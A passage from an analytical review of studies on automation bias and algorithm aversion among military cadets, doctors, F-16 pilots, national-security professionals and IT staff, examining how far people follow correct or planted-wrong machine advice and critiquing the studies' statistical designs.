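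The regression gives little support to the idea that exposure to AI protects people from following wrong advice. Cadets scored higher than civilians on the AI background index, but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for cadet status. Its coefficient was 0.069 (standard error 0.116), a very slight increase in errors that was well within chance. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after controlling for AI background. If West Point's teaching about AI was responsible, it must have worked through something the index misses, such as a habit of checking.

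Practice scores did not predict errors either, but this does not rule out skill as the explanation. Skill has two opposite effects on this measure. Better performers are less likely to give up a right answer, but they have more right answers to give up, and the model appears to include the trials in which people were wrong from the start. These effects could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero, even if skill were the main explanation. Five practice images are also a crude test of ability.

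Skill is the simplest rival explanation. Someone who can see that an aircraft's wings taper the wrong way has a reason to ignore a machine that calls it friendly, while someone who is guessing may sensibly take the advice. A civilian who is guessing and switches to the machine's answer has therefore not necessarily trusted it too much.

Differences in motivation may have contributed. Cadets volunteered after an email from their course director, and identifying aircraft resembles work they may one day do. Those who weren't interested could ignore the email, and more than half of the people contacted did not complete the survey. The civilians had little reason to care about labelling a drawing of an aircraft correctly. Inattentive people would switch their answers more often, like the random clickers in the nine-country data, which would look like more automation bias.

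Kahn and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the surveys took place three years apart. One is that the aircraft task is the same in any year and requires no knowledge of technology. This is true, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the gap, but people may have become more or less willing to believe an AI in those three years.

Kahn and colleagues also reply that language models may dominate discussion among elites without having changed much for the average person, especially outside the United States. But the comparison group consists of young people who have been to university, who are among the most likely to have taken up new AI tools since 2022. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the tools that appeared between the two surveys.

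They also argue that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the civilian data does not affect. That assumes what the study is meant to test. The regression has no separate term for country or year, and it could not separate year from group because every cadet took part in 2025 and every civilian in 2022. Surveying American university students in the same year as the cadets, with the same bonus, would separate the effect of military education from the effects of year and country. Testing new cadets in their first week and again before graduation would show how much they changed at the academy.

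Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors want to test older officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the armed forces. They also suggest laboratory studies of teams whose standing procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm.

### Australian trainees ignored the labels

Trainee officers in Australia showed no measurable response to machine advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested vision AI, software that finds and labels objects in video. They ran the experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, with 54 trainees in August and 27 others in September.

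Each trainee played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and produced an object, and had to decide whether to shoot. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The object was a rifle or a gun in half of the clips, where shooting was correct, and a camera or a phone in the rest, where it was wrong. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or sex. They labelled some clips correctly and others wrongly, in the style of a commercial system, Athena AI, and left the rest unlabelled.

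In August the trainees made the right decision in 77.6% of clips, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the September group. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, and the labels again had no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear clips, 54 trainees | Blurred clips, 27 trainees |
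|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these shares as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they seem to cover all the clips, because they average out to the overall accuracy.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each figure for the blurred clips is based on about 108 decisions, so the difference between two figures has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The margin for the clear clips is about 8 points. West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of the trials where they received it, and the Australians could have followed it at the same rate without the experiment detecting it.

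The Australian study also didn't ask trainees for an answer before showing them the label. The researchers compared decisions on labelled and unlabelled clips, which showed the labels' net effect on accuracy but not whether any individual changed their mind. If a wrong label misled one trainee and made another look more carefully, the two effects would cancel out.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they could see for themselves. People have relied on their eyes all their lives and may prefer them even to a tool they believe is accurate. The trainees' answers after each clip are consistent with this. Most were confident that they had decided correctly, including when they were wrong, and they were more confident about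 the blurred clips than the clear ones.

That confidence was often misplaced. In the researchers' model, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a wrongly labelled stranger in military clothing when he held a rifle, but a 32% chance when he held a camera. In the blurred clips, the chances were 87% and 20%. The model therefore implies that trainees shot the man with the camera between two-thirds and four-fifths of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. They deliberately chose an unfamiliar object because soldiers meet such objects in real operations.

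Correct labels could have helped most on the camera clips, but the published model can't show whether they did because it estimates a single effect of labels for rifle and camera clips together. In the clear footage, trainees nearly always got the rifle clips right without help, so combining the two could hide an improvement on the camera clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear clips 96.1% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, but only 68.9% when it was to shoot. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the camera results. If half of the clips called for each choice, they would average 82.5%, not the reported 77.6%. They do fit if 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, the trainees shot in about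 68% of clips when only half showed a weapon, so they were too quick to fire.

The trainees had good reasons to disregard the labels. The researchers had told them that the labels might be wrong, and if the three kinds of clip were equally common, half of the labels were wrong. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first obvious mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use a system that is right about 80% of the time, so that participants have a reason to use its labels. They also recommend giving participants less time, because some trainees found the 20-second clips slow and had plenty of time to look for themselves.

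Even so, trainees reported that the labels sometimes influenced them. In the blurred clips, they said the label had affected their decision for the worse in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels, and that it had helped in 37.7% of responses to correct labels. The researchers suggest that people liked labels that confirmed what they already thought and disliked those that didn't. This would explain how a label can feel influential without changing the decision.

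### A drone operator's dilemma

A drone operator cannot decide whether a target is worth the risk to bystanders just by looking more closely at the screen, as they might when checking whether a man is holding a rifle. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They decided without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards caution. The AI influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases.

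This is the opposite of the Australian result, and the task may explain the difference. People may give a machine more weight when they can't check its advice against what they perceive directly. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. For example, the labels shown to the Australians described objects, while the drone operators' AI recommended what to do.

The drone experiment also measures something different from the West Point one. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so Kahn and colleagues could count errors. Reasonable officers may disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, so a cadet who changes their mind after AI advice has not necessarily made a mistake. But if cadets attack more readily with an aggressive AI than with a cautious one, some attacks depend on which software they use, even though the facts are the same.

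Cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, rose in the morally difficult cases. Cadets' reports of responsibility may therefore not fully reflect how much control they feel. In the editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026) expect machines to influence moral judgement and responsibility more as they become more autonomous.

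The West Point survey took about 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither shows how cadets treat a machine they know well. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets over three months, with a robot or a human as their ethical adviser.

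## Do AI training and long use change how far people follow a machine?

Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors. Fighter pilots who had resisted an automatic collision-avoidance system came to trust it after it entered service and saved lives. Neither finding shows whether training or long use makes people better at telling a machine's good advice from bad.

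Learning about AI in general is different from working with one particular system. A course can teach an officer that language models make things up, but not how often the model he uses does so in his line of work. He can learn that by using it, if he later finds out whether its answers were right. The AI background index that Kahn and colleagues used combines both kinds of exposure.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

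In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of how far doctors follow a chatbot's wrong diagnoses. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all first completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. The researchers randomly gave 22 doctors the chatbot's own, error-free recommendations and the other 22 a version with deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, then scored the list of possible illnesses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

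*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

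These averages understate the effect of an error because they cover all six cases, and the researchers altered only three. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the altered ones would have been about 29 points, and doctors in the group exposed to errors would have been right in about 62% of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. If the errors affected only those doctors, and they consulted it on every case, their accuracy on the altered cases fell by about 41 points.

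Automation bias, the cause Qazi and colleagues give for that fall, may explain only part of it. The comparison group had correct advice, so the gap includes both the harm done by the errors and the help the other doctors missed. If the doctors would have been right in 75% of the altered cases without any AI (an invented figure), about half of the 29 points would come from not having correct advice.

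The trial shows that 20 hours of teaching did not make these doctors immune to the chatbot's errors, but it can't show whether the course helped. Every doctor took it before the researchers divided them into groups, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 50 points to the same errors, in which case the course helped a great deal, or only 10, in which case it did harm. It could have done harm because it taught doctors to use chatbots as well as to question them, and people who write good prompts may consult a chatbot more often.

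Two related trials can't show whether AI training changes how far doctors follow a machine, because all the doctors in them had been trained beforehand. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 doctors in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. They randomly assigned some of the doctors to receive a nudge intended to make them scrutinise the advice, and compared them with trained doctors who didn't receive it.

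Medical schools are also trying out such teaching. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The researchers call this a pilot and say evidence on automation bias at that stage of training is limited.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

To test training properly, researchers would have to randomise both who takes the course and who gets wrong advice, which makes four groups. They would also have to count how often people reject good advice, because a course can reduce commission errors either by making people better at spotting mistakes or by making them suspicious of everything the machine recommends.

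The invented figures below compare these outcomes when people choose between two options and the machine is right 90% of the time. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong.

| Invented figures | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | d′ | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 77% |
| Course that teaches people to spot errors | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 79% |
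| Course that makes people suspicious | 65% | 30% | 0.91 | 65.5% |

Both courses cut the rate at which people follow wrong advice from 50% to 30%, so they would look equally effective in a trial that counted only these commission errors. But people who took the course in suspicion are hardly better at telling right advice from wrong, and their overall accuracy is more than 11 points lower than with no course, because they reject more of the machine's advice and most of that advice is good.

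The table also shows that even an excellent course adds little when the machine is already accurate. Better error-spotting raises accuracy by only two points because only one recommendation in ten is wrong. A commander might still want the course if those errors are the ones that kill people.

### Three months with a robot adviser

Most experiments on trust last less than an hour. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real automation system, argues that their results may not carry over to daily work because the participants are usually novices with little exposure to the system, their incentives are only a substitute for real ones, and some aspects of trust take longer to develop than a laboratory session allows.

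Tossell and colleagues had 62 US cadets work with an assistant for three months in a simulated command centre, as part of a military strategy course. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot assistant, which had a humanlike face on a small base, and 21 a human one.

At the end, each cadet had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a war scenario. They could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises. They answered first without advice, then again after reading their assistant's written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. They answered a third time after the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died.

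| | Robot adviser | Human adviser | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Changed answer after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) | 30 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 (90%) | 10 (100%) | 28 (93%) |

The near-identical rates for robots and humans don't establish that the two are equally persuasive. With groups this small, the difference between 49% and 48% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so the robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the human.

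Cadets' explanations also didn't match their behaviour well. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others in the robot group made similar comments, yet about half of that group changed their answers after the robot's advice. One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. A survey of attitudes might have suggested that the robot would have less influence than the human.

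The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so nobody can say exactly how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Some people reconsider a hard question when asked it again, and others may guess what the researchers expect. But random wavering can't explain why all 34 cadets who changed their answers after the second recommendation moved towards sparing civilians, as the assistant had just advised.

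The study also had no group that had only just met its adviser, so we can't tell whether the three months cadets spent with the robot raised, lowered or had no effect on the 48% rate at which they changed their answers. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the three months shaped the results. Comparing the robot with the human adviser doesn't help, because both groups spent the same time with their advisers.

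Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after following a machine for a while. They also report that 14 of the 30 cadets who changed their answers at first did not end up back at their original ones, and take this as a sign that the cadets had absorbed some of the new guidance. But very few of them seem to have kept the first advice. Across the whole sample, 20 cadets finished with a different answer from their original one, and 19 of those had become more protective of civilians, as the latest advice recommended.

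The simplest reading is that the most recent recommendation had the most influence. The researchers always gave the two recommendations in the same order, so they can't separate the effect of a recommendation's content from the effect of hearing it last. A third group that heard only the first recommendation and then answered again would show whether people return to their own values without a second one.

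These results don't measure calibration, because the question, like the drone operators' dilemma, has no agreed right answer. To test whether three months of work had taught cadets when to believe their assistant, the researchers would have needed questions that it sometimes got plainly wrong.

### A system that takes the controls

US Air Force pilots have years of experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When an F-16 is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and gives control back to the pilot. It protects pilots who are disoriented or have blacked out and so can't respond to a warning. Auto-GCAS isn't strictly a decision-support system, because it acts instead of recommending. But pilots can switch it off, so leaving it on is a form of deference.

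Engineers had been working on the system since 1983 or earlier. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides by Air Force and Army researchers, describes fierce resistance from pilots, who particularly wanted the final say over their aircraft. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let pilots override the system at any time. Flight tests showed that even a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. Those tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's view.

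This is unusually good evidence about when to override a machine, because the testers measured the consequences of an override. They learned from altitude readings that a pilot's instinct to take over could kill him, which they could not have learned from a course or a general liking for technology.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up by hand when they reached their own limit. They then calculated how much time was left before even a maximum pull-up would fail to clear the ground, and called this the nuisance budget. A system that acts within that time can prevent a crash without annoying the pilot by stepping in too early.

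Test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work and because it pulled up the way they had been trained to. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, and pilots said these made the system easier to predict. Lyons and colleagues warned that the marks could also encourage risky flying, since a pilot who knows exactly when the system will act can fly closer to the ground. Understanding a machine well could therefore lead someone to rely on it for a purpose its designers never intended.

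After the Air Force fitted the system to its F-16s in September 2014, ordinary pilots seem to have changed their minds about it quickly. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, describes a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks. He had an interest in the system's success and gives no figures. But in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Joseph Lyons, who studied the pilots, also recalls that they disliked the idea at first.

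Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The wider project sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, according to slides from the National Academies. Ho and colleagues found that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. Their trust developed through healthy scepticism, the system's reliable performance (including the lives it had saved) and a tendency to blame its faults on hardware.

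A pilot who blamed the hardware was right to keep trusting the rest of the system if a sensor really had failed. If the collision algorithm was at fault, blaming the hardware would keep his trust high and he would learn nothing about when the algorithm fails. The interviews also confirmed part of the earlier worry about the marks on the display. Ho and colleagues concluded that the marks could change how pilots fly on operations.

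The finding of appropriate trust rests on what pilots told interviewers, not on a comparison of when they relied on the system with when they should have. Few pilots can have had first-hand evidence of its main benefit. The ASASI slides list four confirmed saves, so most of the pilots in a sample of hundreds must have learned about them from colleagues. The interviews also could not include any pilot whom the system had failed to save.

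It is harder to say how pilots differed from the engineers and managers who built the system. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the research from 2012 to 2014, which covered all of these groups. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) presented the engineers' perspective and left the comparison to later papers. Skoog's account suggests that the people who tested the system saw its value long before the pilots who would use it. Since the testers included pilots, the difference may have come from seeing the system fly rather than from being an engineer. But people who doubted the idea may also have been less likely to join the programme.

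### What people can learn from a machine that rarely fails

Long use can teach people how reliable a machine is on average, but they learn about rare mistakes slowly. Suppose a targeting aid has been right 100 times in a row. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the operator's experience is barely enough to rule out that error rate, which would mean about 30 mistakes in the next thousand recommendations. The operator also learns nothing from the run about new conditions, such as an enemy who has started using decoys.

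In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers made repeated trips with a reliable system that did part of the driving. Their trust rose slightly early on, then stayed about the same. At the end of the last trip the system failed. Of 22 drivers, 19 took over only after passing a speed-limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. Repeated use had not prepared them for a failure they had never seen, but these figures alone don't show that it made them slower to react, since beginners might have reacted just as late.

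*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, discusses an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stay alert when a machine often fails but their attention drifts when it rarely does. The commentary presents no new data, and the argument is easy to overstate. If one machine fails ten times as often as another, its operators would have to catch 90% of its errors to miss as few as operators of the more reliable machine who catch none.

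A more serious difficulty is that many military users never find out whether the advice was right. An F-16 pilot knows at once if Auto-GCAS has pulled up for no reason, and investigators can study a crash that it failed to prevent. Pfaff contrasts tasks such as classifying enemy vehicles, where someone can in principle check the answer, with plans and predictions of enemy intent. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. A staff officer could use a planning system for years and know how often its plans succeeded without knowing how often he should have rejected them.

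## Do experts reject good machine advice?

Professionals do reject good advice from machines, but in the best-known experiment on the question they also gave little weight to advice from people. In workplaces, practice at a task seems to help people benefit from an algorithm, while the responsibilities that come with seniority make them warier of it.

### Seventy national-security professionals

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 lay people from an online job marketplace. A government employee sent the survey to national-security email lists, and most of the professionals who answered worked for the government or its contractors.

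All participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016; that a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year; and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. After each answer, they saw advice and could revise their estimate.

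All participants received the same numbers, and only the label differed. Some read that each estimate came from an algorithm. Others read that the weight estimate came from another person and the forecasts were averages of predictions by competitors in a forecasting tournament. The forecasts did come from the tournament, and averaging is a simple algorithm, so either label was defensible for them.

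Lay people gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the roughly 30% that people usually give in advice experiments. The overall gap between the two groups was 0.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce.

The finding is therefore mainly about how experts treat advice in general. The professionals lacked the lay people's preference for algorithms, but Logg and colleagues did not find that the professionals trusted an algorithm less than a person. Similarly, in an earlier study they cite that involved no machine, practising attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about a verdict.

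Organisations can also neglect good advice. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national-security professionals about why US intelligence agencies have not systematically used prediction markets and polls in their reports, although these methods often predict better than traditional analysis. The forecasts come from crowds of people, so distrust of machines can hardly explain the agencies' reluctance.

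Lay people also give advice too little weight, though the professionals seem to have given it even less. In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, and told others that the advice came from one of those people. Participants moved their own estimates 34% of the way towards the algorithm's and 24% of the way towards the single person's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved all the way towards the algorithm's and halfway towards the person's.

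It is less clear whether expertise caused the difference. Asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), the professionals averaged 3.7 and the lay people 2.3, so many of the professionals were not regular forecasters. Nobody tested their forecasting skill. They were also about seven years older on average than the lay people, and 67 of the 70 were men. The main analysis pools the four tasks, so it can't show whether the professionals relied less on the advice about cyber sanctions, which they might know about, than on the advice about a stranger's weight.

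### Did ignoring the advice make the professionals less accurate?

Logg and colleagues scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error. For a yes-or-no event it is:

Brier score = 2 × (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

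Logg and colleagues report that professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from people. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, lay people were more accurate, and they conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate. But the advice was not very good. The last column below shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who answered 40% to every question.

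| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Score of the advice | Score of a 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes | 1.55 | 0.72 |
| Britain starts to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| **Average** | | | **0.68** | **0.59** |

Copying the advice exactly would have been worse on average than answering 50% every time. Whether the advice helped depended on a person's initial forecasts. The invented forecaster would have scored 0.59 by ignoring the advice and 0.61 by moving halfway towards it on every question.

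The tournament's forecasters may still have been sensible. The sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline, and an event with a 12% chance sometimes happens. Three outcomes are too few to show that taking more of this advice is a good policy.

The accuracy results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The label made no overall difference to accuracy, so if lay people did better with the algorithm label, the professionals must have done worse with it. Yet the professionals gave little weight to the advice under either label, so the label should hardly have changed their scores. With only about 35 professionals for each label, one group may have started with poorer forecasts by chance. Although the experiment is good evidence that the professionals took less advice, it is weak evidence that this made them less accurate.

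### When a low weight is the right weight

An expert who gives little weight to a machine may be calibrated. Suppose that an analyst and a machine both estimate the size of an enemy force, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If E is the analyst's typical error and M is the machine's, the most accurate combination gives the machine this weight:

weight of advice = E² / (E² + M²)

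In the invented figures below, the machine's typical error is 100 troops.

| Analyst | Typical error alone | Best weight for the machine | Typical error after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 | 0.8 | 89 |
| As good as the machine | 100 | 0.5 | 71 |
| Expert | 50 | 0.2 | 45 |

The expert should move only a fifth of the way toward the machine's advice and would lose little accuracy by ignoring it, while the novice would lose a great deal. An experimenter who saw the expert give the advice a weight of 0.2 and the novice 0.8 might conclude that the expert was averse to algorithms, although both had used the advice as well as possible.

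The best weight is lower still when the analyst and the machine make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same reports. If r is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

weight of advice = (E² − rEM) / (E² + M² − 2rEM)

With a correlation of 0.5, the expert's best weight is exactly zero, because the machine adds nothing to what the expert already knows.

Discounting advice is a mistake when experts think they are better than they are. If an analyst's typical error is 100 troops but he believes it is 50, he will move 20% of the way toward the advice when he should move 50%. His final error will be about 82 troops instead of 71. To tell this analyst from a true expert, researchers need to measure how accurate people are without help, which Logg and colleagues did not report for the professionals.

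### Confidence in one's own judgement

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues suggests that confidence in their own judgment, rather than distrust of the algorithm, makes people less willing to rely on it. They asked 403 lay people to choose which estimate would decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases. They were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's, but less than in the algorithm's.

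Self-confidence therefore made people use the algorithm less, but they still preferred it overall. Participants chose before seeing the information they would use, so the experiment doesn't show how experts choose after studying a case and forming a view.

National-security officials tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 of them, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. If overconfidence makes professionals discount advice, the same training should make them weigh advice more heavily. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of officials the training before the whole group does a forecasting task with advice.

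### IT staff with seven years' experience gained the most

*Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, by Allen and Choudhury, reports a workplace experiment with support staff at a large Indian technology company. Unlike the forecasting study, it included people with a range of experience and a machine that was usually right. The staff spent about a quarter of their day on help tickets, which are requests to fix problems such as a lost password or a server fault.

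For each ticket, the staff had to find the right set of instructions among more than 7,000, which could easily take 30 minutes. The company had built a tool that compared the ticket's text with every set and listed the most likely matches. The user chose one and checked details such as the server address, and the tool then carried out the instructions. Nobody told the staff that the tool's top recommendation was right for 90% of the tickets.

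After an hour of training, 153 volunteers each had four hours to resolve eight tickets. In most cases these were four problems that each person saw twice with slightly different details, once with the tool and once by hand. The order was random. Users who didn't like any of the tool's suggestions could release the ticket for someone to do by hand later, and the researchers counted released tickets as unresolved.

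Overall, staff resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% without it. This small average difference combines large gains for some people with large losses for others. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's resolution rate was with the tool than without it.

| Years of IT experience | People | All tickets | First time the person saw the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
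| 3 or fewer | 45 | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | 38 | −5 | +5 |

To describe the shape, Allen and Choudhury fitted a curve to the tool's advantage over working by hand. With Y for years of experience, the part that depends on experience is:

0.085 Y − 0.006 Y²

The curve peaks at about seven years (0.085 / (2 × 0.006)). Fitting two straight lines, which doesn't assume a curve, also showed a rise followed by a fall.

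The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. Staff with three years or fewer did clearly worse with the tool in both columns. The most experienced staff did clearly worse than those with over six and up to nine years across all tickets, but on tickets people hadn't seen before the gap shrinks to 16 points, which chance could produce in groups of this size. The gain for staff with over three and up to six years also disappears in the last column.

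Staff rejected a correct top recommendation in 14% of the tickets they handled with the tool, or about 16% of the tickets where the top recommendation was correct. Allen and Choudhury call this an "error of commission", although that term usually means following wrong advice. In nearly four-fifths of these cases, the person released the ticket without choosing anything. If staff had always accepted the top recommendation, they would have had the right instructions for 90% of tickets instead of 80%.

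The least experienced staff rejected good advice about as often as the most experienced. Beginners tended to give up on the harder tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer than those the beginners attempted. In interviews, the beginners said they didn't know enough to judge what the tool proposed. This lack of confidence is the opposite of the overconfidence in the beginner's bubble.

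The most experienced staff released easy tickets as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain which ones they released. On the tickets they attempted, they tended to do better with the tool than less experienced colleagues, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. They may also have picked tickets they already knew how to solve.

Counting a released ticket as a failure makes the veterans' caution look more harmful than it would be at work. In a normal week, a veteran who released a ticket could then fix it by hand, which would take some of his time but still help the user.

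### Why the veterans held back

In interviews, experienced staff gave two main reasons for rejecting the tool's advice, and both could be sound. They believed they knew things about the company's systems that the tool did not, such as how a change to one server can affect others. The tool also showed only the name of a proposed solution, with no reasoning. One man with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

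The best reason for an expert to override a model is having knowledge that the model lacks. If a route-planning aid relies on yesterday's data and recommends a bridge that an officer knows was destroyed this morning, the officer should ignore the advice, however accurate the aid usually is. But experts may think they have such knowledge more often than they do. Allen and Choudhury suggest that this is more likely in fields such as geopolitical forecasting, where unclear causes make it hard to learn from experience. Long practice in those fields may add confidence without adding much skill, which could help explain the forecasting results.

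The veterans also felt more accountable than their junior colleagues. If a wrong instruction brought down an important server, they would have to explain it. This changes the decision even when everyone agrees how accurate the tool is. Suppose that accepting the right recommendation saves 30 minutes of searching, and that a person can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, accepting its advice pays only if:

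0.9 × 30 minutes > 0.1 × the cost of a mistake

So if a mistake costs more than four and a half hours, it is better to reject a recommendation that has a 90% chance of being right. A senior employee who expects a failed server to cost a day's work is right to refuse, or at least to check first. A junior may accept the same recommendation because he hasn't considered that the server could fail. A researcher who counted only correct and incorrect decisions would say that the junior used the tool better.

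Experts might also resist machine advice to protect their professional standing, even when they have nothing against machines. For example, skilled analysts might override a machine in 20% of cases, because they sometimes know better, and unskilled analysts in 5%. A manager who can't judge the decisions and gives an analyst a 50% chance of being skilled should raise that to 80% after seeing one override (0.20 / 0.25). Both kinds of analyst then have a reason to override the machine more often than they should.

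The IT experiment provides no evidence for this mechanism. Staff told the researchers that they didn't feel the tool threatened their jobs and that they welcomed help with work they considered menial, so threat can't be the main reason the veterans rejected its advice. Allen and Choudhury expect more resistance where an algorithm does the work that defines a profession or earns its members a living, but they did not test this.

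Experts may also reject good advice because they remember a machine's past errors. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which Logg and colleagues discuss, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it was still more accurate than the human alternative. They forgave human mistakes, including their own, more easily. Before they saw any mistakes, they either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Someone who has used a tool for years will have seen more of its failures than a newcomer, and many of the Australian trainees reported losing trust after seeing such failures.

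This can't explain much of the discounting in either study of expertise, because the national-security professionals had never seen the algorithm's record and the IT tool was new to everyone. Allen and Choudhury found no sign that veterans learned to trust or distrust the tool at a different rate during the four-hour session, though that may have been too short to show a difference. Past experience with other machines could still have influenced both groups.

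### Practice and seniority pull in opposite directions

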